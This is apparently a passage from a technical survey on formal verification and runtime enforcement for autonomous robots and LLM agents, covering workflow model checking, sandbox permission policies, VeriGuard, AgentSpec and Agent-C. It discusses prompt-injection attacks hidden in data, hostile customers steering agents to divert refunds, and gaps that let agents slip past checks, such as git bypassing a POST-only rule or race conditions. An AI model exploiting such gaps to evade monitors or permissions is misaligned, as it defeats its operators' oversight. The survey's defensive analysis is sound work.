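Timing is another possible gap. When a module combines outputs from several others, the chaining rule assumes that each output stays available once produced. The rule sets no limit on how old an output can be, so the agent might combine its current position with a radiation reading from the previous waypoint.

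### How strong the evidence for each module is

The simulator's position sensors have no noise, so testing the localisation module in simulation would have shown little. The researchers instead read the module's code and confirmed that its messages can contain only one position at a time. This meets the contract, but a position that was ten metres wrong would also meet it.

For navigation, the researchers sent the rover to 47 random places. It stopped 21.4 centimetres from the target on average. Their tolerance was 25 centimetres in each direction, so they concluded that the module met its contract. But in the worst run, the rover stopped 43 centimetres away. The tolerance allows only about 35 centimetres even diagonally, so at least one run failed. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be wrong. With results ranging from 8 to 43 centimetres, it must be at least 3.7 centimetres,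 so the researchers probably meant 4 centimetres.

The researchers noticed a weakness in their first AJPF formulas for the agent. The formulas required the agent to inspect eventually after arriving at a waypoint, but the "inspect" action does not name the waypoint, so a program that skipped waypoint 4 could satisfy the formula by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers therefore also checked that the agent comes to believe it has made the inspection. This check is better, but the agent's plan adds that belief immediately after the order to inspect, so the belief does not show that the sensor took a reading.

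Contracts make it easier to replace a module because only the new module needs checking. To demonstrate this, the researchers wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny. Its proof shows that when radiation is dangerous, the order to return appears somewhere in a list of commands. The original contract is stricter because it requires the agent's command to be the order to return.

The method is less useful for groups of robots. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their method would suit 20 of them. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar components, which the method cannot handle. Nine concerned teams of a fixed size, and the method would need to be extended to cover them.

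### Building a monitor from a formula

The proofs about both rovers depend on assumptions that may fail during a mission, and monitors can detect some of these failures. A monitor sees only the beginning of a run, so "true" and "false" are not enough. It needs three verdicts:

- **Satisfied:** the formula will hold however the run continues.
- **Violated:** the formula will fail however the run continues.
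- **Not yet known:** the answer depends on what happens next.

Take the rule that a rover may not move until its modules are ready:

¬move U ready

U means "until". The modules must become ready at some point, and the rover must not move before then. If φ stands for the whole formula and ○ means "at the next step", φ can be written as

φ = ready ∨ (¬move ∧ ○φ)

The monitor therefore reports "satisfied" and stops if the modules are ready. If they aren't ready and the rover moves, it reports "violated" and stops. Otherwise it waits for the next message and checks φ again.

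For more complicated formulas, a tool builds two state machines, one that accepts runs satisfying the formula and one that accepts runs violating it. Both process each message. The formula is violated once the first machine can no longer accept any continuation of the run, and satisfied once the second can't.

The following invented trace applies three formulas to the simulated Curiosity, with a wind value of 5 or more counting as strong:

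1. ¬move U ready
2. □ (wind ≥ 0)
3. □ (wind ≥ 5 → ◇ mast_closed)

| Step | Modules ready | Moving | Wind | Mast | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 2 | closed | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2 | yes | no | 2 | closed | satisfied | not yet known | not yet known |
| 3 | yes | yes | 3 | closed | satisfied | not yet known | not yet known |
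| 4 | yes | no | 3 | open | satisfied | not yet known | not yet known |
| 5 | yes | no | 7 | open | satisfied | not yet known | not yet known |
| 6 | yes | no | −1 | open | satisfied | violated | not yet known |

At step 6, the wind sensor has broken and reports −1. The Dafny model classifies conditions as "fine" when the wind and radiation values are both below 5. The proof about this classification is still valid, but the agent now treats a gale as calm weather. Cardoso and colleagues built a monitor for the assumption about sensor readings, and it would raise an alarm.

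The monitor can never reach a verdict on Formula 3. The mast may still close later, so no finite trace can violate the formula, and another gust may come, so none can satisfy it. If we add a deadline and require the mast to be closed by the next message, the formula becomes □ (wind ≥ 5 → ○ mast_closed), and the monitor reports a violation at step 6.

### What the monitors cannot detect

For the nuclear rover, a tool called VANDA generates the monitors from the contracts. It avoids the problem with "eventually" by checking each message separately. For example, any message with a red status must also contain the order to return. However, the rule VANDA produced from this guarantee covers only dangerous radiation and leaves out the return after the last waypoint.

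VANDA translates guarantees but not assumptions. This saves computing time, and when one module supplies another, a broken assumption usually shows up as a broken guarantee of the supplier. But no module supplies the environment, so broken assumptions about it can go undetected. For example, if the radiation sensor breaks and reports −1, the rover treats the reading as safe because the program classifies every value below 120 as green. No monitor raises an alarm, because the guarantee applies only to readings of 0 or more. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding monitors for assumptions as future work.

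They also write that a property of the whole system holds if no monitor reports a violation. This claim is too strong, because a violation may still occur later. The main text uses the verdict "false" for a violation, but a footnote uses it for the absence of one. Anyone connecting these monitors to an emergency stop would have to find out which meaning the software uses.

A monitor is also limited to the information it receives. The researchers had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it is at. If a published belief is wrong, the monitor receives the same wrong information. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2021), in *Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy*, point out that sensors can produce data faster than a BDI agent can reason about it. Developers therefore filter the data, and a monitor that reads only the filtered data cannot detect that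 the filter removed something important.

Over 30 runs, the monitors made almost no difference to the time the nuclear rover needed. Earlier experiments with ROSMonitoring also found little overhead, as long as the monitors only reported violations and did not block messages.

### Comparing a model, a simulation and real trials

Both rovers existed only in simulation, so no physical trial could show whether the simulator was right. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, ran physical trials with BERT2, the robot that hands over table legs. They estimated how often a handover succeeds with a cooperative person using a probabilistic model in PRISM, a simulation and the real robot, then compared the results. They call this approach corroborative verification and validation.

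| Method | First estimate | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM model | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 handovers | 87.8% of 500 handovers |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% of 100 handovers | Not repeated |

The first two estimates disagreed mainly because the simulated robot often dropped the leg, which the model did not allow for. In a separate test, the real robot's grip failed only three times in 100 attempts, so both estimates were wrong, because the model left out dropped legs and the simulation included far too many. In the trials with volunteers, the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times.

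Webster and colleagues then gave the simulation more realistic weights and materials, gentler pulls and occasional tracking errors. Correcting the model was harder. Entering the measured sensor error rates changed almost nothing, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until it ran out of time after 100 seconds, so one bad reading rarely mattered. But the measured rates applied to whole handovers. With only one reading per sensor, the model's success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped legs and a rare software crash brought it down to 88.0%:

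0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The factors are the probabilities that the robot senses the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and doesn't crash.

A disagreement between methods shows that something is wrong, but not what. The fault may lie in either model of the system, in the translation of the requirement, or in a tool. Finding the fault here took the grip test, video recordings and sensor logs.

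The final agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had adjusted the model and the simulation to match the trials, so the three figures of about 88% are closer to one measurement than to three independent ones. After 100 handovers, the true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 93%, which is above the 60% required for a research robot but below the 95% required for a factory. A stronger test would have been to predict the results of a new trial, for example with a different object.

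The simulation also revealed a fault that the other two methods had missed. In one of the 500 handovers, the control program crashed because the software that plans the arm's movements did not respond in time. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 physical trials. The simulator's heavy use of the computer may have caused the crash, but more trials could not completely rule out such a crash on the real robot.

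### Asking a robot for its reasons

In a nuclear store, workers and inspectors need to understand why a robot acts as it does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a central unit that combines a BDI agent with an "explainer". All the system's information passes through this unit or is copied to it, so the explainer can record which sensor readings led to which beliefs, and which beliefs triggered which plans.

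An operator could ask, "Why did you go to waypoint C instead of B?" The explainer would look up the record and answer that the agent had detected an obstacle on the way to B. It could also show a picture of the obstacle, so that the operator could check whether the agent was right.

An inspector could ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The agent would evaluate the order without carrying it out, and the explainer would report what prevents it, such as a drum of radioactive waste that is too close. Inspectors could use such questions to test safety rules before anyone connects the agent to a real robot.

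The design was a proposal that had not yet been implemented, and existing agents would probably need changes before they could evaluate an order without acting on it. Each question covers only one situation. If the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the answer about waypoint X will repeat the error.

### From evidence to permission

Before a robot may operate, an independent body often has to certify that it complies with regulations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. Developers can use standards to demonstrate compliance, but most standards say little about autonomy. Regulators may also need to know why a system acted as it did, for example whether a car was speeding because it had the wrong speed limit or because it was avoiding an accident.

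Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers so that each can have its own kind of evidence:

- The reaction layer handles immediate control, such as steering around a drum. Engineers can assess it much as they assess existing automatic controls.
- The rule layer follows explicit rules, such as returning when radiation is high. Formal verification suits this layer best, because the rules can serve as the specification.
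- The principle layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover, such as finding an injured person in an area of high radiation. It is the hardest to certify, because people have to agree on the principles and their order of priority first.

An assurance case brings the evidence together. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. It also sets out the conditions of use and the assumptions. For the nuclear rover, it might look like this:

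- **Main claim:** the rover inspects every waypoint, or returns to the entrance if it detects dangerous radiation.
- **Conditions of use:** one particular store, with a correct map and enough battery power.
- **Argument:** each module meets its contract, and the contracts together imply the main claim.
- **Evidence:** the code review, the simulated runs, the AJPF results and the proof about the radiation sensor.
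- **Assumptions:** position estimates are accurate, and the radiation sensor works.

Writing the case this way makes the missing guarantee easier to notice. The claim that the rover inspects every waypoint depends on the claim that it reaches every waypoint, which no contract supports. A reviewer could ask for a contract that covers arrival, or for a plan for the rover to return to the entrance or call for help after a failed move.

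DO-333, a supplement to the main guidance on aircraft software, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. Developers must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false. They must also justify its assumptions, and they still have to test the software on the computer that will run it. Under rules like these, the AJPF results for the nuclear rover would need more support, because the researchers translated the contracts into AJPF formulas informally.

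The US standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for driverless vehicles. It leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their methods, so the quality of the argument and of its review matters a great deal.

A safety case could have the same structure if an LLM made the rover's decisions. Developers could still chain the contracts, because the rules depend on what a module guarantees and not on how it works. But AJPF needs explicit plans and beliefs, so developers would have to replace its proof with other evidence that the agent meets its contract. The assumption about the agent's inputs would also be harder to write. The BDI agent receives a status of green, orange or red, while an LLM that examines camera images might treat a sign on a wall as an instruction.

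## Checking LLM agents before they run: workflows, permissions and specifications

AJPF could check the platoon's agents because a programmer had written their plans as code, but an LLM agent has no such plans. Its software sends the LLM the task, the record so far and a list of tools, carries out the tool call the LLM returns, adds the result to the record and repeats. The choice of the next call depends on billions of weights, and no current tool can prove much about a network that large. Engineers who want a guarantee before the agent runs have to check instead the workflow that calls the LLM, the permissions the agent has and the rules its actions must obey.

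Of the 38 studies reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 15 check something before the agent acts, and most of those need a workflow that is fixed in advance. The review grades the evidence for nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven claims get the lowest grade, which means further studies will probably change the figures substantially, and none gets the highest.

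The review's counts, such as "15 of 38", are rough. One author screened the studies in May 2026 and did not keep the individual records. When three authors screened the results of a repeated search in September, they mostly agreed with one another, but the search had returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten relevant studies that the first search had missed.

### Turning a workflow into a graph

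Many developers limit which decisions the LLM makes by using frameworks such as LangGraph, in which the program defines a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as an LLM call, a tool call or a person's approval, and its edges are the permitted moves from one step to the next. The LLM may choose between edges but cannot add any.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from programs in four frameworks, so nobody has to write a model by hand as researchers did for Remote Agent.

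Some of the tool's checks concern only the shape of the graph. Xavier and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming emails and drafts replies. A developer adds a drafting step for ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so the agent never sends those replies. A test with only urgent emails would miss this error. The tool finds the step with no way out and returns the path that leads to it. It also looks for exits that no path reaches and for loops that never lead to an exit.

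Two checks cover human approval. The simpler one passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere. The stricter one removes all human steps and searches for sensitive tools that the agent can still reach. If it finds one, the agent can reach that tool without approval.

Even the stricter check can miss a fault. Suppose an agent pays refunds with this workflow:

```
start -> read request -> human approval -> pay -> confirm -> exit
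confirm -> pay    (if the bank reports an error)
```

The workflow passes because removing the approval step makes the payment step unreachable. But the second edge lets the agent pay again without another approval. To catch this, the developer needs a rule that a separate approval must come before each payment.

Agentproof translates such rules into finite automata, which are small state machines. This one has three states: "no approval", "approved" and "violation". Approval moves it from the first state to the second, and a payment uses up the approval and moves it back. A payment in the state "no approval" is a violation. The tool then explores every reachable pair of a workflow step and an automaton state, much as SPIN explores a model together with the negated property:

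| Step | Place in the workflow | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | no approval |
| 1 | read request | no approval |
| 2 | human approval | approved |
| 3 | pay | no approval |
| 4 | confirm | no approval |
| 5 | pay | violation |

With six steps and three states, there are at most 18 pairs to explore. The tool follows every edge, so it doesn't have to predict the LLM's choices. The graph over-approximates the agent's behavior, so a rule about the order of steps that holds on every path holds whatever the LLM writes. Over-approximation can also cause false alarms. For example, the second payment is harmless if an error from the bank always means that no money has left the account.

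Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. They report that 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, which must mean five and ten workflows. They say these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common the faults are in real products. Also, a missing approval step is a fault only if someone requires approval.

Agentproof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, far less time than AJPF needed for one follower in a platoon. The main reason is that it tracks a single position in the graph and ignores the data. In the paper's definition, an execution follows one edge at a time, so when a workflow splits into parallel branches, the tool examines each branch as a separate path and does not check the orders in which their steps can interleave. It would therefore miss a fault like the one in the first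 corridor design.

The result also depends on the extracted graph being correct. For LangGraph, the tool infers a step's type partly from its name, so it could classify an automated step called "human review" as one performed by a person.

Some frameworks let a program change the graph while it runs, for example by adding an agent to a team. The earlier result then no longer applies, so the verifier has to check the new graph. Many LLM agents have hardly any graph to check. The basic cycle of choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again is one LLM node with edges to every tool and back. With ten tools, this graph permits 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 calls. Agentproof would correctly report that the agent can make a payment without approval, which the developer already knew. These agents have no plan until the LLM produces one, so a guarantee has to come from limits on what each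 call may do.

### Does the new policy allow anything the old one forbade?

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where a supervisor program checks outgoing requests against a policy. An agent that works for hours will sometimes need something the policy forbids, and someone must then decide whether to extend its permissions. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) introduces a way to analyse such changes with a solver and traces the method to earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon's cloud business.

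The first step is to write the policy as a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. Suppose a coding agent may read from two websites, one with code and one with software packages. With h for the website and m for the type of request, where GET reads and POST writes, the old policy is

(h = code ∨ h = packages) ∧ m = GET

The agent now needs to post comments on the code site and proposes

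(h = code ∨ h = packages) ∧ (m = GET ∨ m = POST)

A request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids makes this formula true:

new ∧ ¬old

An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula. If none do, the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade. Here the formula simplifies to

(h = code ∨ h = packages) ∧ m = POST

so the solver finds a solution and returns it as an example.

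The example may mislead the reviewer, because a solver returns one solution at a time. If it returns a POST request to the code site, the reviewer sees what the agent asked for and may approve the change without noticing that the new policy also lets the agent upload software packages. A better query compares the proposal with a limit set in advance, such as "read from both sites, write only to the code site". The formula new ∧ ¬limit has one solution, a POST request to the package site, and has none once someone corrects the proposal. NVIDIA describes this kind of check for its policy prover, which establishes whether an agent's modelled permissions stay within boundaries the operator has defined.

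A person could check two websites and two types of request by hand, but real policies also specify programs, file paths and ports, and there are 65,536 port numbers alone. A solver analyzes the formula as a whole, without trying every combination.

The same technique can show whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in a production system, which an AI agent then tries to shorten. If the agent leaves out a pair of brackets, the result is

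production ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443

Since ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, this allows port 443 everywhere. Tests that cover only production would all pass, but a solver would return port 443 outside production as a counterexample.

*Policy prover*, the documentation of another such tool, lists ready-made queries, including whether an agent can send data to a destination that isn't on an approved list. If the solver finds no solution, the property holds for every possible value of the variables, but the proof covers only what the formula describes. For example, a policy might block POST requests to the code site but let the program git connect to it. The agent can then still write to the site, because git has its own way of sending changes. If the formula represents writing only as POST requests, a valid proof can lead to the false conclusion that the agent has read-only access.

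Permissions also apply to one request at a time. An agent may need to read customer records and may need to post public comments, and a policy that allows both also allows it to post the records. Forbidding either action would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job. A proof about a BDI agent covers the agent's choices, though not their outcomes, whereas a proof about permissions covers only the limits within which the LLM chooses. A proof about permissions is therefore most useful when anything the agent could do within those limits is tolerable, as with an agent that can only read public web pages.

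### A policy that an LLM writes and a verifier checks

Someone still has to write the policy. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, give this job to an LLM too. The user states a rule in ordinary language, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", and the system does the following:

1. An LLM writes a short Python function that decides whether to allow an action, along with conditions that the function must satisfy.
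2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. It generates tests and corrects the function until they pass.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the system revises the function or the conditions and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

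Nagini has to prove a statement of the form

{pre} p {post}

This means that if the precondition holds when the function p starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. For the email rule, the precondition could be that the input is a list of addresses, and the postcondition could be that p returns "allow" only if every address ends in "@example.com". During operation, the system runs p before each action.

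Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four LLMs on a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in the data it reads. The attacks succeeded in about 50% to 64% of attempts without a defence, depending on the LLM, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler defence that asked an LLM directly whether each action broke the rules also prevented every attack from succeeding, but agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks with VeriGuard.

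The benchmark can't show how much of this comes from the proof. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for attacks outside the benchmark, since it covers every input that meets the precondition.

Two other tests measured whether VeriGuard enforced access rules correctly. It made no errors on questions about hospital databases. On a set of web tasks forbidden to some users, it judged 95% to 97% of cases correctly, but the rules permitted 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked.

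Errors like these can occur even when the proof is valid. The function needs its inputs in a fixed format, and an LLM extracts them from the agent's text while the agent is running. VeriGuard's instructions to the LLM include an example. The email recipients in the text are alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", but the extracted list contains alex@example.com and dona@example.com, an address that does not appear in the text. If Dona works for another company, the function checks an invented company address and allows the email. The proof about the function assumes that the extracted inputs are correct, a weakness it shares with the proofs about the Curiosity rover, which assumed that the sensor readings were correct.

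The conditions can also be wrong. Suppose the LLM writes both the function and the postcondition to accept any address ending in "example.com" rather than "@example.com". An address at notexample.com then passes, and Nagini proves the function correct. Because the system may revise either the function or the conditions after a failed proof, a successful proof shows only that the function meets the conditions, which may not match what the user wanted. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the conditions, which is hard for people who use the system because they can't write the conditions themselves.

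### A valid formula with the wrong meaning

An early measurement of this problem comes from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark in which LLMs translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language that states the starting situation and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Planetarium tests planning problems, so these percentages don't show how accurately current models translate safety rules. The gap between syntax and meaning still matters, because software can detect a syntax error but usually can't detect a wrong meaning.

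The refund workflow shows what can go wrong. The requirement is that a person must approve every payment before it happens. An LLM could plausibly translate this as

¬pay U approve

which means that no payment happens until there is an approval. The formula is well formed and resembles the sentence. But it concerns only the first payment, because it says nothing about what happens after the first approval. In the workflow, every path passes through the approval step before reaching the payment step for the first time. A model checker therefore reports that the workflow satisfies the formula, although the agent can pay twice with one approval.

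The formula is also too strict. "Until" requires an approval at some point, so a run in which the person refuses and the agent pays nothing counts as a violation. Both errors disappear with the weaker operator W, which works like U but also accepts runs in which the second event never happens:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ □ (pay → ○(¬pay W approve))

The first part covers the first payment. The second part says that after each payment, there must be another approval before the next one.

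A false clean result can be worse than no result, because a developer who trusts it may skip the test that would have exposed the second payment. Running more proofs doesn't help, because the formula does hold, even though it allows the second payment. One remedy is to have a tool list short runs that the formula allows, such as "approve, pay, confirm, pay", and ask the person responsible whether each is acceptable. Anyone who understands refunds can answer without knowing temporal logic.

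More recent experiments by Anthropic measured how much an LLM depends on being told the rule that a program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of such a rule. In one method, the model argued informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule and eight when the model had to infer it from the code.

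Models are getting better at such inference. Using a different method, in which models reviewed the code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five. Code also contains many clues about its purpose, which a single sentence from a user often doesn't.

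### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few developers considered them. The trading firm Jane Street gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years to verify. Each line of code needed about 23 lines of proof and half a day of work.

LLMs can now write much of a proof, and a proof assistant can check it, so nobody has to trust the LLM. In October 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, adds that the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which apply to the compiled machine code and cover 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries. The proofs average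 about 750,000 lines per entry point, so people are unlikely to read them.

The project also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Random tests would rarely create those conditions, but a proof has to cover them.

The specifications were unusually easy to obtain because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement that the entry point never crashes under certain conditions. Nearly every program should meet that requirement, so nobody had to decide what the library was for. By contrast, no existing test contains a workflow rule such as requiring one approval for a refund, or two above a certain amount.

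*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision and a verifier proved 49,280 statements about it. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying such code by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects. A verifier can detect only defects that break a property someone has stated, so as proofs take less effort, stating the right properties becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

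Verification tools are also becoming easier to use. *FM Meets AI* (Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, 2026) gives coding agents a way to select a suitable one, a task that used to require an expert. However, *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that investment in formal methods does not improve AI security by default, and that people have to direct the tools at real security problems.

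For LLM agents, one such problem is the software that enforces their permissions. A proof about a policy assumes that the supervisor program blocks exactly the requests the policy forbids, and proofs that take less effort could eventually establish that too. So far, the proofs about the 123 libraries apply only to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. A supervisor that handles requests from many agents at once would probably run several threads, and the order of their steps would matter again.

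## Enforcing rules on LLM agents while they run

A permission policy limits which calls an LLM agent may make, but many safety rules concern their order. For example, a shop's customer-service agent has to read and change orders, but it should do so only after it has verified the customer's identity. Nobody can predict which calls the LLM will choose, but runtime enforcement can block a forbidden call before it reaches the tool.

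### Authentication before access

Let "lookup" mean that the agent calls the tool for finding a customer's account, and "access" that it reads or changes an order. With the weak "until" from the refund example, a first attempt at the rule is

¬access W lookup

This forbids access until a lookup has taken place, but it ignores what the lookup returned and whose order the agent opens. A better version includes that data:

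□ (access(o) → ◆ found(owner(o)))

Here o is any order, owner(o) is the customer it belongs to, found(u) means that a lookup has returned customer u, and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". In the following invented conversation, order 17 belongs to Ana and order 42 to Ben:

| Step | Proposed call | First version | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 17 | violation | violation |
| 2 | Look up an email address, with the result "user not found" | allowed | allowed |
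| 3 | Read order 17 | allowed | violation |
| 4 | Look up another address, with the result "Ana" | allowed | allowed |
| 5 | Read order 17 | allowed | allowed |
| 6 | Change order 42 | allowed | violation |

The first version catches only the most obvious mistake. At step 3 it lets the agent open an order for someone it has failed to identify, and at step 6 it lets Ana change Ben's order.

Even the better version checks only the records, not the identity of the person asking for them. If an email address is enough for a lookup, anyone who knows Ana's address can read her orders without violating the formula.

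### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and an action to take if the condition is true. The authentication rule could look like this:

```
rule @authenticate_first
trigger get_order_details
check !owner_identified
enforce stop
end
```

At step 1 of the conversation, the following happens:

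1. The LLM proposes to call `get_order_details` for order 17.
2. AgentSpec holds the call back and finds the rules that this event triggers.
3. It runs the function `owner_identified`, which searches the record for a lookup that returned the order's owner.
4. The function finds none, so the condition is true and AgentSpec ends the task.

Instead of `stop`, the rule could require a person's approval for the call, run a fixed action, or report the problem to the LLM and let it choose again. The rule is easy to read, but what it enforces depends mostly on `owner_identified`, an ordinary function that a developer or an LLM has to write. If that function accepts a failed lookup, the rule has the same fault as the first version above.

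Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write programs, control a household robot and drive a car. The programming agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

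Without AgentSpec, the household robot completed dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With AgentSpec it completed none in any of the ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The checks add milliseconds of delay. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the programming rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results provide little evidence of protection against dangers that nobody has described.

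### Agent-C: a constraint on the next call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, go further with a system called Agent-C. It translates the rules into logic and uses an SMT solver, the kind of tool that compares permission policies, to decide whether a call may go ahead:

1. Agent-C keeps a trace of all earlier calls and their results.
2. The LLM writes the name and inputs of its next call.
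3. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns order 17.
4. The solver determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules if this call came next.
5. If one exists, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call and makes the LLM write something else, such as a lookup or a question to the customer.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the LLM an error message to work from.

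At step 1 of the conversation, the trace is empty and the LLM tries to read order 17. The rule requires an earlier lookup, and no later event can supply one, so the solver finds no solution.

A rule can also require a future action, such as writing a log entry after each access. Agent-C allows the access because the agent can still write the log entry afterwards. If the agent then tries to finish without writing it, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it can't undo the access.

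Agent-C stops forbidden calls before they reach the tool. When developers run the LLM themselves, Agent-C can delete just part of its output, because it has access to the probabilities of all possible next words or word fragments. OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide these probabilities for GPT-5 and Claude, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, in which another LLM plays the customer. They measured conformance, the share of runs that followed the policy, and utility, the share that followed the policy and also completed the task:

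| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
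| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The evaluation of Agent-C also included 34 tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules, for example by diverting a refund to a different account. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100%. In the shop tasks with hostile customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

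Agent-C stops every call that violates the policy it enforces, so the 100% result is expected. The utility figures are more informative. GPT-5's gain on the shop tasks was not much larger than the variation between trials, while Qwen3-32B more than doubled its utility. Without Agent-C, 29% of GPT-5's runs on the airline tasks broke a rule. Preventing all of these violations raised utility by only about five percentage points, so compliant runs often still failed the task.

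For Qwen3, the comparison also included AgentSpec and DynaGuard, which uses a separate LLM as a judge. On the shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and 37% utility, while DynaGuard reached 77% and 10%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's utility was 39%, slightly higher than Agent-C's, but its conformance was only 79%. Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's results depend partly on the quality of their translation.

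Agent-C increased the average time per task for Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds, or by 44%. AgentSpec took 409 seconds and DynaGuard 494.

### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules so far, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof holds for any LLM because it doesn't depend on how the LLM chooses its calls. It covers only the listed rules and the tool calls that Agent-C observes, not the agent's messages to the customer, so the agent could still promise a refund that it isn't allowed to pay.

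The rules can also be wrong. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the example rule printed in the paper accepts only a lookup by email. An agent following that rule would have to turn away a customer who gives a correct name and postcode.

Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data while it works, which can fail in a system with several agents. Suppose a rule allows the agent to cancel only orders that have not yet left the warehouse. Agent-C checks order 17 and finds it still in the warehouse, a warehouse agent ships it, and then the cancellation goes through. The rule is broken because the situation changed between the check and the action, which is also why the two robots in the corridor collided.

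### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

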